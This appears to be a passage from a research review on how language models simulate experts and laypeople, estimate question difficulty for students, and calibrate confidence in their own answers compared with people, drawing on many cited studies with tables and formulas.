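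The researchers also tried three remedies. The first was to add instructions to the prompt that performance should match the role's field and level of knowledge and that irrelevant details should not affect it. The second was to have the model answer without a role and then revise its answer in the role. The third combined the two. In the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, these remedies reduced the effect of irrelevant details without making expert roles harmful. In the smaller models, they did not have this benefit and often lowered accuracy. None of them consistently made accuracy follow the role's expertise more closely, and revision often made accuracy follow it less closely. The researchers suggest that models stayed too close to their first answers, which would especially affect roles that should do badly.

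### Why studies of expert roles disagree

Studies disagree partly because they compare the expert role with different things. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) found that Vicuna-13B, an early open model, did better on MMLU when playing an expert in the subject than an expert in something else. The study didn't test the model without a role, so it is unclear whether the matching role raised scores or the mismatched one lowered them.

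*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) compared giving a model a role with giving it none. It tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects, and a later version covers nine open models, some from 2024. None of the roles significantly improved accuracy, most made no significant difference, and some lowered it. Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than others. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a matching expert role can give higher accuracy than a mismatched one without giving higher accuracy than no role.

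Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy rose considerably when they picked the best role for each question. But they could identify that role only by checking the answers, and with 162 roles, at least one will often be right by luck. When they tried to predict the best role in advance, they often did no better than choosing at random.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports larger losses. The table below gives the percentage of MMLU questions that five small models answered correctly. The two R1 models are reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

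| Model | Default prompt | Matching expert | Average of 12 roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

Accuracy fell about as much on average across the 12 roles as it did with the matching expert, even though some of the roles, such as a critic and a safety monitor, have nothing to do with expertise. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from adding any role description at all. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on social science fell from 77.3 to 21.8 percent. A model that had only lost access to its knowledge would still get about 25 percent by guessing among the four options, so the role description probably disrupted how the model gave its answers.

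Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested two of the same models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that expert roles were mostly harmless. The difference may be due to prompt length, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a single short sentence, whereas Hu and colleagues had a model write fuller descriptions. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6 percent to 68.0 percent with the shortest descriptions and to 66.3 percent with the longest.

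The effect of an expert role also depends on the task. Hu and colleagues had another model mark answers to open-ended tasks out of ten. Expert roles raised the marks by 0.65 for extracting information and by 0.60 for science and technology questions, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. The researchers think roles help with style and format, which models learn late in training, but interfere with recalling facts learned in the first phase. On their account, the science role gave the answers a structure that the marking model preferred, but added no knowledge.

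*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on 1,140 open-ended questions with 38 expert roles. The roles made answers show more expertise but made them less clear. They worked best for requests for advice and in medicine and psychology, while models did better without a role when explaining concepts in law, finance, science and technology. A reader who judges an answer by how expert it sounds could therefore see an improvement that would not show up on a multiple-choice test, even if the role added no knowledge.

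### Playing someone who knows less

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022; revised in 2023 to include GPT-4) gave an early sign of a problem. The researchers had models answer as imaginary participants in well-known experiments. In one experiment, the participants estimated quantities such as the number of bones in an adult human. Five of the ten questions came from an earlier study of 52 real people, whose estimates varied widely.

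With several newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median answer to these questions was exactly right, and at least half of the simulated participants gave it. Most simulated participants correctly gave the melting point of aluminium as 660 degrees Celsius. Aher and colleagues called this a "hyper-accuracy distortion". They did not see it in earlier GPT models, and suggested that training models to be more truthful might have caused it. But the prompts identified participants only by title and surname, and did not tell the models to play someone with limited knowledge.

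Later researchers gave that instruction, and the problem remained. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, who gave 71,789 answers to questions about short texts. The prompt told the model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old and added that the pupil might not always be right. On the half of the data used for comparison, real pupils got 68.7 percent right. The models got between 95.6 percent and 98.5 percent right. GPT-5.4 scored 97.4 percent, and Gemini-3.7-Flash had the highest score, 98.5 percent.

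The published comparison does not include the models' scores without the role. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so the role could have lowered it by at most 1.5 to 4.4 points, depending on the model, while the models scored 27 to 30 points above the pupils. More capable models were further from the pupils, and random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any model did.

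Balog and Bakken had more success when they limited the information available to the model. In their system, the model extracts a few statements from the text, then answers using only those, to imitate a child's limited working memory. This narrowed the gap for several models. However, the answers to reading questions are in the text, so the experiment tests whether a model can imitate weak comprehension. Physics questions without a text also require the model to ignore facts it learned in training.

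Models playing novice learners also reason differently from real ones. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) reports that the models were more coherent, wordier and more focused on reaching a solution than real learners. Giving the models more context made them even more coherent and wordier.

Giving a model a role can lower its performance on some tasks. Salewski and colleagues had Vicuna-13B play a game in which it chose ten times between two options with unknown average rewards. It earned less when told to act as a child of 2 or 4 than as someone aged 13 or 20. The rewards were random, so the model could not have memorised the right choices.

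### Claims and behaviour in the same role

In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) separately measured what a model claims to know in a role and how it behaves in that role. They invented similar-looking names for obscure real products, substances and organisations, such as "Psyllyer humb" for "psyllium husk", a food supplement. They then told models to play people who knew little about the subject and had never heard of the item.

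Two models were each asked 96 times whether they knew a real item, and both stayed in role by never claiming to. In a separate experiment, five models rated real items with good reputations an average of 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a 1-to-7 scale. The difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 across these models, all from the recent GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families.

Even if real names look more familiar than invented ones, that does not explain the results for household chemicals. Models rated real items with favourable facts 0.29 points above their invented counterparts, and items with documented hazards 0.57 points below theirs. Familiarity alone should have moved both ratings in the same direction. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the matching was imperfect and that the spelling of a name may still suggest something good or bad. They also had no ratings from people who did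 not know the items, and such people might show some of the same difference. Still, a model's statement that it does not know something is not enough evidence that the knowledge has no effect on its answers.

### Inability or training?

There are two main explanations for why models answer too well in these roles. Models may be unable to keep what they know from affecting their answers, or they may be able to but have been trained so heavily to answer correctly that the training overrides the role.

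The ratings that Lee and colleagues collected favour the first explanation, since a rating has no correct answer for training to reward. The change that Aher and colleagues saw between older and newer models favours the second, although those models also differed in other ways. The memory limit that Balog and Bakken used fits both, because no model can use information it no longer has.

A better test would compare the same model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. If that training is the cause, the earlier version should make mistakes at a realistic rate. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models with and without assistant training struggle to "unknow" facts. Those without it can reproduce many typical human errors, but usually make them less often than people do. This suggests that assistant training is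 at most part of the cause.

Researchers could also train a model on real people's answers, including the wrong ones, and then test it on new questions. If it made the same mistakes as people, the first explanation would be wrong, at least for that model. If it did not, the model may lack information about what people get wrong. Researchers could check this by asking it which answer most laypeople would choose. If it correctly picks a common wrong answer, but gives the right one when playing a layperson, it has that information and is not using it in the role.

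*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* proposes simulating a person with two models. One plays the person, and the other estimates the probability that someone with that background would know a given fact. The system then accepts the first model's answer with that probability. If the second model estimates that 30 percent of laypeople know a fact, the simulated layperson would use it about 30 percent of the time. The simulation would no longer depend on the first model's ability to suppress its own knowledge, but it would be only as realistic as the second model's estimates.

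## Do models' estimates match how real experts and laypeople perform?

A system that simulates a person by first estimating what that person knows will work only if its estimates are accurate, and so will a model that compares itself with experts and laypeople. To check such estimates, researchers would have to ask a model to predict how experts and laypeople would score on a set of questions, then give the same questions to real members of both groups. No one appears to have done this.

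The evidence is less direct. Some of the tests that Xu and colleagues used have published scores for real people, and other researchers have compared models' difficulty ratings with real students' results. In these comparisons, models tend to underestimate how hard students find exams, and they only roughly identify which questions are hard.

### Who counts as an expert?

GPQA, the hardest test in Xu and colleagues' study, has the clearest human scores, which *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises. Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65 percent of the 448 questions right, or 74 percent excluding questions that the experts later identified as flawed. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34 percent right, despite spending over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access.

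Crowdworkers got about 35 percent of questions right across all subjects on MMLU, which supplied the high-school and college questions. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes people without expertise as scoring close to chance, citing the research behind MMLU.

Chance is 25 percent on both tests, because each question has four options. If people know a share k of the answers and guess blindly at the rest, then

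accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

Under this assumption, the GPQA experts knew 53 percent of the answers and the non-experts knew 12 percent. If a model correctly judges that a layperson knows almost nothing, it should still predict that they will get two or three answers out of ten right by guessing, unless the wrong options are unusually tempting.

GPQA Diamond, a widely used subset of GPQA, contains the 198 questions that both of the experts who checked them got right and most of the non-experts got wrong. This selection guarantees those experts a perfect score on the subset and the non-experts a very low one, so researchers would have to test new people to find out how well people do on it.

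GPQA defined expertise by academic training. Other researchers let people describe their own expertise, with mixed results. In Hartmann (2026), *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, 73 people read Reddit comments and decided whether the word "they" meant several people, nobody in particular or one specific person. The 41 native English speakers who had listed "English language" among their skills on Prolific, a recruitment website, got 68.5 percent right, while the 25 native speakers who had not listed it got 69.0 percent.

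Hartmann recruited seven local students who had done well in linguistics classes. They averaged 80.8 percent, even though nearly all spoke English as a second language. With so few students, their lead over the crowdworkers was not statistically significant. Hartmann suspects it was unclear to the people who ticked "English language" that it meant linguistics.

Expert accuracy in this one experiment depends heavily on who counts as an expert. The self-described experts got 68.5 percent right, and the students got 80.8 percent. A majority vote of both groups got 86.2 percent, and the best individual, a student, got 95.7 percent. A model's estimate of how well "an expert" would do could be close to one of these figures and far from the others.

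Self-ratings matched performance better in Park, Tark and Gong (2026), *ExPerT*, where 40 students researched topics in chemistry, computer science and business with a chatbot. They rated their expertise in each topic on a five-level scale and took a nine-question quiz. Self-rated novices averaged 5.1 to 5.8 correct answers across the topics, while those who rated themselves proficient or expert averaged more than 7 on every topic. The largest gap was 2.2 questions, in chemistry.

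Only these students' ratings predicted their scores, perhaps because they rated themselves on the topic of the quiz, whereas Hartmann's crowdworkers chose a broad label that might cover many skills. But few students rated themselves highly. They also took the quiz after spending 25 minutes on each topic, during which the chatbot showed them both ordinary answers and answers adapted to their self-rated expertise, so the quiz partly measured what each group had just learned.

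### Placement against real people's scores

The GPQA results make it possible to redo the earlier physics example with measured group accuracy. GPT-4o estimated 5.8 out of ten for itself and got 4.1. The example added invented estimates of 9 for an expert and 3 for a layperson. If the experts' real score is 6.5 and the non-experts' 3.4, the other-minus-self scores are

expert: (9 − 6.5) − (5.8 − 4.1) = +0.8

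layperson: (3 − 3.4) − (5.8 − 4.1) = −2.1

The table below compares these results with the ones from role-played accuracy and with two other possible baselines.

| Person | Score used for that person | Other-minus-self score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4.1 (role-played accuracy) | +3.2 |
| Expert | 6.5 (GPQA experts) | +0.8 |
| Expert | 7.4 (GPQA experts, without flawed questions) | −0.1 |
| Layperson | 4.1 (role-played accuracy) | −2.8 |
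| Layperson | 3.4 (GPQA non-experts with web access) | −2.1 |
| Layperson | 2.5 (blind guessing) | −1.2 |

Most of the apparent error in how GPT-4o places itself relative to experts disappears when real experts' scores are used. It would have placed itself 0.8 questions too low, or almost exactly right if the flawed questions did not count, though the second result is only rough because GPT-4o's own score still includes those questions. The error relative to laypeople shrinks less. GPT-4o would have placed itself 2.1 questions too high relative to the non-experts, which Moore and Healy call overplacement.

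GPT-4o overestimated its own score by 1.7 questions, so it would have judged the gap between itself and another person correctly only if it had overestimated that person's score by 1.7 as well. It would have had to predict 8.2 for an expert (actual score 6.5) and 5.1 for a GPQA non-expert (actual score 3.4).

Xu and colleagues found that, overall, estimates for the layperson were below role-played accuracy. If that was true of GPT-4o on GPQA physics, it predicted that the layperson would answer fewer than about 4.1 questions correctly, and it overplaced itself by at least one question relative to the non-experts. But if real laypeople could only guess, the correct prediction would have been 4.2, and GPT-4o might have been almost right.

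The comparison has other weaknesses. The human scores cover all GPQA subjects, but the model's score is for physics. People's scores may differ by subject, as GPT-4o's did. The non-experts were highly skilled and could search the web, so they were not laypeople in the ordinary sense. They also had plenty of time, while the prompts told GPT-4o not to write out any working.

### Estimating what students find hard

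Much more data exist on students, because exam boards test new questions on them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used such data to check difficulty estimates from 21 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5. The questions came from four tests:

- 667 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), each tried out on more than 300 medical students
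- 793 reading questions from Cambridge English exams
- 1,338 reading and writing questions from the SAT, an American college admission test
- 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT

The models received each question with its answer options and the correct answer, then rated its difficulty from 0 to 1 for the medical questions, from 1 to 100 for the Cambridge questions, and as "easy", "medium" or "hard" for the SAT questions. Unlike in Xu and colleagues' task, they did not have to solve the question first or estimate how many students would get it right. Providing the answer separates judging difficulty from solving, but it might also make a question look easier to the model than it does to a student.

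Li and colleagues compared each model's ratings with the students' results using Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It measures how similarly two lists put the same items in order. If there are n questions and no ties, and d is the difference between a question's positions in the two lists, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

ρ is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose five questions are numbered 1 to 5 by how hard students find them. A model that swaps the first two and the next two, ranking them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, has a ρ of 0.8. A model that ranks them 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 has a ρ of 0.3.

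The 21 models averaged 0.28, slightly worse than the second of these orders. They did best on SAT mathematics (0.41) and worst on the medical exam (0.13). The table shows some of the models, with their average accuracy when they took the tests themselves.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ρ with student difficulty | ρ after averaging over proficiency prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 43 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
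| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 95 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| All 21 models | 82 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation, 0.44, while the newer and more accurate GPT-5 had only 0.34. Li and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are not reliably better at this task, and that high performance often hinders it.

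Their figures support only part of this. In all five cases where they tested a smaller and a larger version of the same model, the larger one did better. Across the 21 models, accuracy on the questions correlated at about 0.9 with the quality of the difficulty estimates (ρ), mostly because the weakest models were poor at both. The relationship disappeared only among the nine models with an average accuracy above 90 percent, whose ρ values ranged from 0.27 to 0.44 in no clear order.

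It is also unclear how well people would judge the questions' difficulty. Li and colleagues did not ask teachers or examiners to rate the same questions, but they cite earlier evidence that experts' ratings agree only weakly with measured difficulty. The models did poorly, with a ρ of 0.28, but human experts might do no better.

### Overestimating students

Spearman's correlation doesn't measure whether the overall level of the ratings is right. A model that rated every question as much too easy could still have a ρ of 1 if it got the order right. Predicting how many questions out of ten a student will answer correctly also requires the right level.

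Li and colleagues therefore also looked at how the ratings were distributed. The real difficulties varied widely, while the models' ratings were bunched together and too low, which means the models overestimated the students. Because the ratings were so similar, they also barely separated moderately hard questions from very hard ones.

Part of the gap on the medical exam may come from the scales. The measured difficulties run from 0 to 1.3, but the prompts asked for a number between 0 and 1, so no model could give the highest values. The prompts also defined only the ends of the scale, as easiest and hardest, without explaining what a rating of 0.6 would mean for students.

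Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) found similar results on a separate exam. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, they had ten models rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national ENEM exam. The best models ranked the questions moderately well, but the models systematically underestimated how hard the questions were. They did considerably worse on questions with images. Brant and colleagues suggest using models to screen new questions without treating their estimates as authoritative.

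Li and colleagues found that the models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results, especially among the stronger models, so agreement between models is weak evidence that an estimate is right. Combining ratings helped somewhat on SAT mathematics, where ρ rose from 0.56 for the best model to 0.66 for a group of the best models, but adding models beyond the fourteenth lowered ρ again. On the medical exam, every model added after the best one made the result worse.

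These overestimates do not necessarily contradict Xu and colleagues' finding that models give low estimates for laypeople. A student preparing for a medical exam is not a layperson in medicine, and Xu and colleagues compared the models' estimates for laypeople with the models' own scores. The two results could both be right if models lower their estimates when a prompt mentions a layperson and otherwise assume that people find most questions manageable, but neither study tested this.

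### Rating questions as a weak, average or strong student

Li and colleagues also told the models to rate the questions as a student with low, medium or high proficiency. The medical exam prompt, for example, told the model that it was a weak student with low-level medical proficiency. If a model understood what weak students find difficult, such a prompt could bring its ratings closer to real ones.

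No role helped consistently. The same role could improve a model's ranking on one test and worsen it on another. When GPT-5 played a weak student, its ratings spread out more and looked more like the measured difficulties, but were still too low.

Averaging a model's ratings across the proficiency prompts raised the mean ρ from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute this to averaging out noise and do not think the models successfully imitated students. One could test this interpretation by averaging the same number of ratings collected without any roles. If ρ rose as much, the roles would have contributed nothing to the improvement.

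Part of the gain may arise simply because averaging allows a finer ranking of the questions. A single rating on the SAT can take only three values, so a model gives thousands of questions the same rating, but the average of several ratings can fall between those values. Consistent with this, the gains were largest on the two SAT tests, at 0.09 and 0.10, and smallest on the medical exam, at 0.03.

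### The curse of knowledge

People who know something often struggle to imagine not knowing it, so they overestimate how many others know it. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. Li and colleagues apply the term to models and try to trace the effect to the questions that models themselves get right and wrong.

They treated the 21 models as a class of students taking the four tests and applied the Rasch model, a standard way for exam boards to separate the ability of test-takers from the difficulty of questions. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and assumes that

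P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50 percent. It rises to about 73 percent when ability is one unit above difficulty and falls to about 27 percent when it is one unit below. The researchers choose the ability and difficulty values that best fit the table of right and wrong answers. A question that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty value, β.

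This measured how difficult each question was for models, which Li and colleagues compared with how difficult it was for students. They also counted the questions that more than 90 percent of the models solved, both in the whole test and in the third of questions that students found hardest.

| Test | Mean ρ of models' ratings | ρ of difficulty for models | Solved by over 90% of models: all questions | Solved by over 90% of models: hardest third |
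|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.13 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.30 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

On the medical exam, 70.4 percent of the questions that students found hardest were solved by more than 90 percent of the models, almost the same share as in the whole test. How hard students found a question was therefore a very weak predictor of whether models would struggle with it. On the other tests, the students' hardest questions were also harder for models than the rest, but between a fifth and a third of them were still solved by nearly all models. Questions that students found easy but most models got wrong were rare, making up at most 1.3 percent of the students' easiest questions on any test.

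Li and colleagues write that difficulty for models matches difficulty for students even less well than the models' ratings do. That is true for the best models' ratings, but there is almost no difference for the average model's ratings, which the table uses.

The poor match on the medical exam is partly a ceiling effect. If nearly every model solves the same three quarters of the questions, their answers contain almost no information about which of those questions are harder. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes the same problem with simulated test-takers in general and cites a study in which strong models scored as high as the top 1 to 5 percent of American pupils on national reading and mathematics tests. The answers of those pupils alone would also be a poor guide to what other pupils find difficult.

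Telling the models to answer as a weak student also did little to lower their scores, typically changing accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on the medical exam fell from 94.6 to 93.9 percent, and GPT-4o's rose from 95.2 to 96.0 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that the models' tendency to give correct answers overrides the role.

This explains why simulated students are a poor substitute for real ones, but it does not show that knowing the answers caused the low difficulty ratings. A model could be unable to fail a question on purpose and still know, as a teacher can, that most students fail it. The weakest models had the worst rankings, so there is no sign that more knowledge generally made the ratings worse. A better test would compare questions that students find equally hard, some of which the model can solve and some of which it cannot. If the curse of knowledge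 were responsible, the model would underestimate the difficulty mainly of the questions it can solve.

### Ratings for students and the models' own errors

Li and colleagues made this comparison differently, by checking whether each model gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions it got wrong than to those it got right. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got wrong has a higher rating than a randomly chosen question it got right. If the ratings are unrelated to the model's errors, the AUROC is 0.5.

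The average was 0.56. GPT-5 did best, with 0.67. Its highest result on any test was 0.73, on the Cambridge questions. Li and colleagues call this "metacognitive blindness" and conclude that models cannot reliably predict their own limitations.

That conclusion goes beyond the experiment. The models were shown the correct answers and asked how difficult the questions were, not whether they would get them right. On the medical exam, even perfect ratings of student difficulty would have predicted the models' errors poorly, because students and models struggled with largely different questions. Strong models also made few mistakes. GPT-5 got only about 36 of the 667 medical questions wrong, so its AUROC on that test is quite uncertain.

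The result is evidence against the simple explanation that models rate how hard a question is for students by how hard it is for them. If they did, their ratings should have followed their own errors much more closely.

### Predicting how many people, and which people, answer correctly

The share of people who get a question right is more useful than a difficulty rating for comparison with Xu and colleagues' estimates, because the shares for ten questions add up to an expected score out of ten. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reviews several attempts to predict this share or a related measure of difficulty. In one experiment, models' difficulty predictions were off by 13 to 33 percent on average, which the researchers judged not accurate enough.

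Another group measured how uncertain nine open models were about each Cambridge reading question instead of asking them for an estimate. They used the probability of the first token and how much the answer changed when the options were reordered. They then trained a separate statistical program to predict the share of correct answers from these measures and the text of the question. The typical error was 0.165, or about 17 percentage points if the shares run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. Adding the uncertainty measures to the text made the predictions more accurate.

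Similarly, *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* mentions a 2026 study in which features of a model's solution, such as the number of steps and the mistakes it suggested students might make, predicted the difficulty of new mathematics questions. Models' outputs may therefore contain more information about how hard people find questions than their direct ratings do. But researchers need results from real students to extract this information, and someone who asks a chatbot about "a layperson" does not have them.

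Predicting an average is also easier than predicting what a particular person knows. *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026) used a collection of texts for each participant to simulate that person's answers to 36 general-knowledge questions. The model often chose the same answer as the participant, but was too confident in its choices. When used to predict which questions each participant would get right, it did worse than always predicting "right", which would have been correct nearly two thirds of the time.

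The same experiment shows that the choice of questions can change whether a model should place itself above or below people. On questions from a published test, the model got 81 percent right and the participants got 63 percent. On 24 new questions that were not publicly available, the model got 60 percent right and the participants got 65 percent. The published questions may have been in the model's training data, or the new ones may have covered topics it was weaker on.

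### Matching a group's opinions

Models seem to represent laypeople much better in research on legal opinions. Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have done or understood, and judges usually have to rely on their own intuition. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) examines whether models could provide a cheap check on that intuition. It repeats three published experiments on how ordinary people judge legal situations, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions.

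He ran each decision in a new session and randomly assigned sessions to different versions of a case. The model therefore had no access to its earlier answers and could not compare versions and adjust its answers to fit. He also used situations unlikely to appear in the training data, because a model may simply recite the law when given a textbook case.

The models reproduced several patterns that differ from what legal textbooks say. When judging negligence, they gave more weight to whether someone had followed common practice than to the costs and benefits of precautions. They judged that a lie about an important detail undermined consent less than a lie about the basic nature of a transaction. They also judged hidden fees in a contract to be more enforceable than fair. Their judgements about hidden fees were closer to those of ordinary consumers than to those of legal professionals.

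Models have read a great deal of law, yet their judgements resembled those of laypeople. This does not necessarily contradict the curse of knowledge, because giving an opinion that resembles a group's is a different task from predicting how many questions the group will get right.

Training a model to answer correctly pushes it towards medical exam answers that many students do not know. Judgements about fairness have no answer key, so the same training does not obviously push the model towards the lawyers' view. People also often express opinions about fairness, so models' training texts contain many examples of them. Those texts contain much less information about which exam questions people would fail, because people seldom write about gaps in their knowledge that they have not noticed.

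A model's opinion can also match a group's even if the model can't predict what that group thinks. Suppose consumers rate a hidden fee 5 out of 7 for enforceability, lawyers rate it 3, and a model rates it 4.5. The model's rating is closer to the consumers'. But if someone asked it to predict each group's rating, it might answer 4.5 for both, or predict a higher rating from lawyers than from consumers. To place itself between experts and laypeople, a model has to predict both groups' ratings and the distance between them.

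Arbel found the models less reliable at estimating that distance. They were better at identifying which features of a case matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters, and their ratings exaggerated some effects and understated others. This may be good enough for a legal researcher who only wants to know whether a feature matters. Predicting test scores also requires getting the size of the effect right, because a model can correctly rank an expert above a layperson and still misjudge both scores by several questions.

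## How well do models judge their own accuracy, compared with people?

How a model ranks itself against experts or laypeople depends as much on its estimate of its own score as on its estimate of theirs. GPT-4o overestimated its own score on GPQA physics, which would have distorted its comparison with experts even if its estimate of their score had been exact. People also overestimate themselves, so the fairest way to compare their self-assessment with a model's is to give both the same questions and ask how confident they are.

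In these comparisons, models often overestimate their accuracy more than people do, though some recent models do not. Models do better at the separate task of telling which of their answers are likely to be right.

### The same reasoning questions for people and models

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, compared people with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1 and two small Llama models. To get questions that the models were unlikely to have memorised, they used a program to derive new facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. The program applied logical rules to known facts, for instance by reversing a relation or chaining two facts together. For example, if a person is located in Kyoto and Kyoto is in Japan, that person is located in Japan. The researchers removed ambiguous relations, and GPT-4o turned the derived facts into 10,000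 yes-or-no questions with known answers, each beginning "Is it true that".

Each model reasoned through a question, answered it, listed the facts it had used and gave the probability that its answer was right. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by between 22 percentage points (o1) and 59 (GPT-3.5). Sun and colleagues give the range as "between 20% and 60%", meaning percentage points. GPT-3.5's average confidence was 94 percent, while its accuracy was 35 percent.

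The researchers also recruited 588 people online, who each answered ten questions from a hand-checked subset of 2,000 and gave their confidence in each answer. A bonus scheme rewarded them for reporting their confidence honestly. The computer drew a random number between 0 and 100. If it was below the participant's stated confidence, she won the bonus only if her answer was right. Otherwise, the number was her percentage chance of winning. If she exaggerated her confidence, the bonus would sometimes depend on her answer when the random number would have given her a better chance.

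The table shows the results, in percent, for the 2,000 shared questions. The last two columns come from straight lines that Sun and colleagues fitted to the answers.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overestimation (points) | Accuracy at 100% confidence | Accuracy at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66 | 70 | 4 | 81 | 76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 95 | 60 | 42 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 94 | 26 | 84 | 58 |
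| o1 | 81 | 96 | 15 | 92 | 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | 85 | 24 | 84 | 69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62 | 95 | 33 | 64 | 60 |

People were about as accurate as GPT-4o but overestimated themselves far less. The human figures exclude 43 participants who reported confidence below 50 percent on at least half of their questions. Confidence that low makes little sense because each question had only two possible answers, so the other answer would be more likely. With everyone included, people's average confidence was about 67 percent and their accuracy about 65 percent, so the exclusion does not explain why they overestimated themselves less than GPT-4o.

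Differences in procedure may have contributed to it. The models had to write a justification before giving their confidence, while people gave only an answer and a number. Xu and colleagues found with AFCE that models can be less overconfident when they estimate their score without answering. When Sun and colleagues multiplied each model's confidence in its facts by its confidence in its reasoning, GPT-4o's overestimation on the full set fell only from 30 points to 24.

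### What happens when confidence falls

People and the better models were similarly overconfident when they were certain. When people gave 100 percent confidence, they were right 81 percent of the time, and GPT-4o was right 84 percent of the time. The difference appeared at lower levels of confidence. Sun and colleagues describe it with the equation

accuracy = a + b × (confidence − 1)

Here *a* is the accuracy at full confidence and *b* is how fast accuracy falls as confidence falls. Both would be 1 for a perfectly calibrated respondent. For people, *b* was 0.52, so their accuracy fell more slowly than their confidence, and their overestimation shrank as confidence fell. When they said they were 50 percent sure, they were right 54 percent of the time. For GPT-4o, *b* was 2.65, so when its confidence dropped from 100 to 90 percent, its accuracy dropped by more than 26 points and its overestimation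 rose from 16 points to about 32.

Sun and colleagues call this a Dunning-Kruger effect. They suggest that a person asked about a Roman emperor can remember that she knows little Roman history, whereas a model cannot detect what is missing from its training data. They did not test this explanation.

The name does not fit well because the Dunning-Kruger effect concerns differences between individuals, with the weakest overestimating themselves most, while b compares answers from a single model. Among the models, b was lowest for Llama-3.2-3B, one of the weakest, and highest for GPT-4o and o1, the two most accurate. GPT-3.5 did have the lowest accuracy and the largest overestimation, but that is because nearly all the models gave about 95 percent confidence regardless of their accuracy.

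A high b also means that a model's confidence is informative but varies over too narrow a range. Someone who knew GPT-4o's line could get fairly well-calibrated estimates by reading "100 percent" as 84 percent and "90 percent" as 58 percent. Confidence accounted for 9 percent of the variation in whether GPT-4o's answers were right, compared with 5 percent for people's answers. The human figure may be lower partly because it combines people who use the scale differently.

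Users do not make this correction on their own. In a second experiment, 1,161 people answered questions, and some then saw a model's answer, with or without its confidence, before revising their own. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy by 5.6 points and their overestimation by 4.2 points. When they also saw the model's confidence, accuracy rose by 7.1 points and overestimation by 7.6 points. The harm was greatest when the model's confidence was between 80 and 90 percent, which is low for these models. In that range, seeing the answers did not make people more accurate but raised their overestimation by 13 to 16 points.

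### Average confidence and telling right from wrong

A respondent's average confidence can match its accuracy even if its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer seven of ten questions correctly. Model A gives every answer 70 percent confidence, while Model B gives 90 percent to the seven correct answers and 60 percent to the three wrong ones.

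| | Average confidence | Overestimation | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 0 points | 0 points | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 81% | 11 points | 25 points | 1 | 0.12 |

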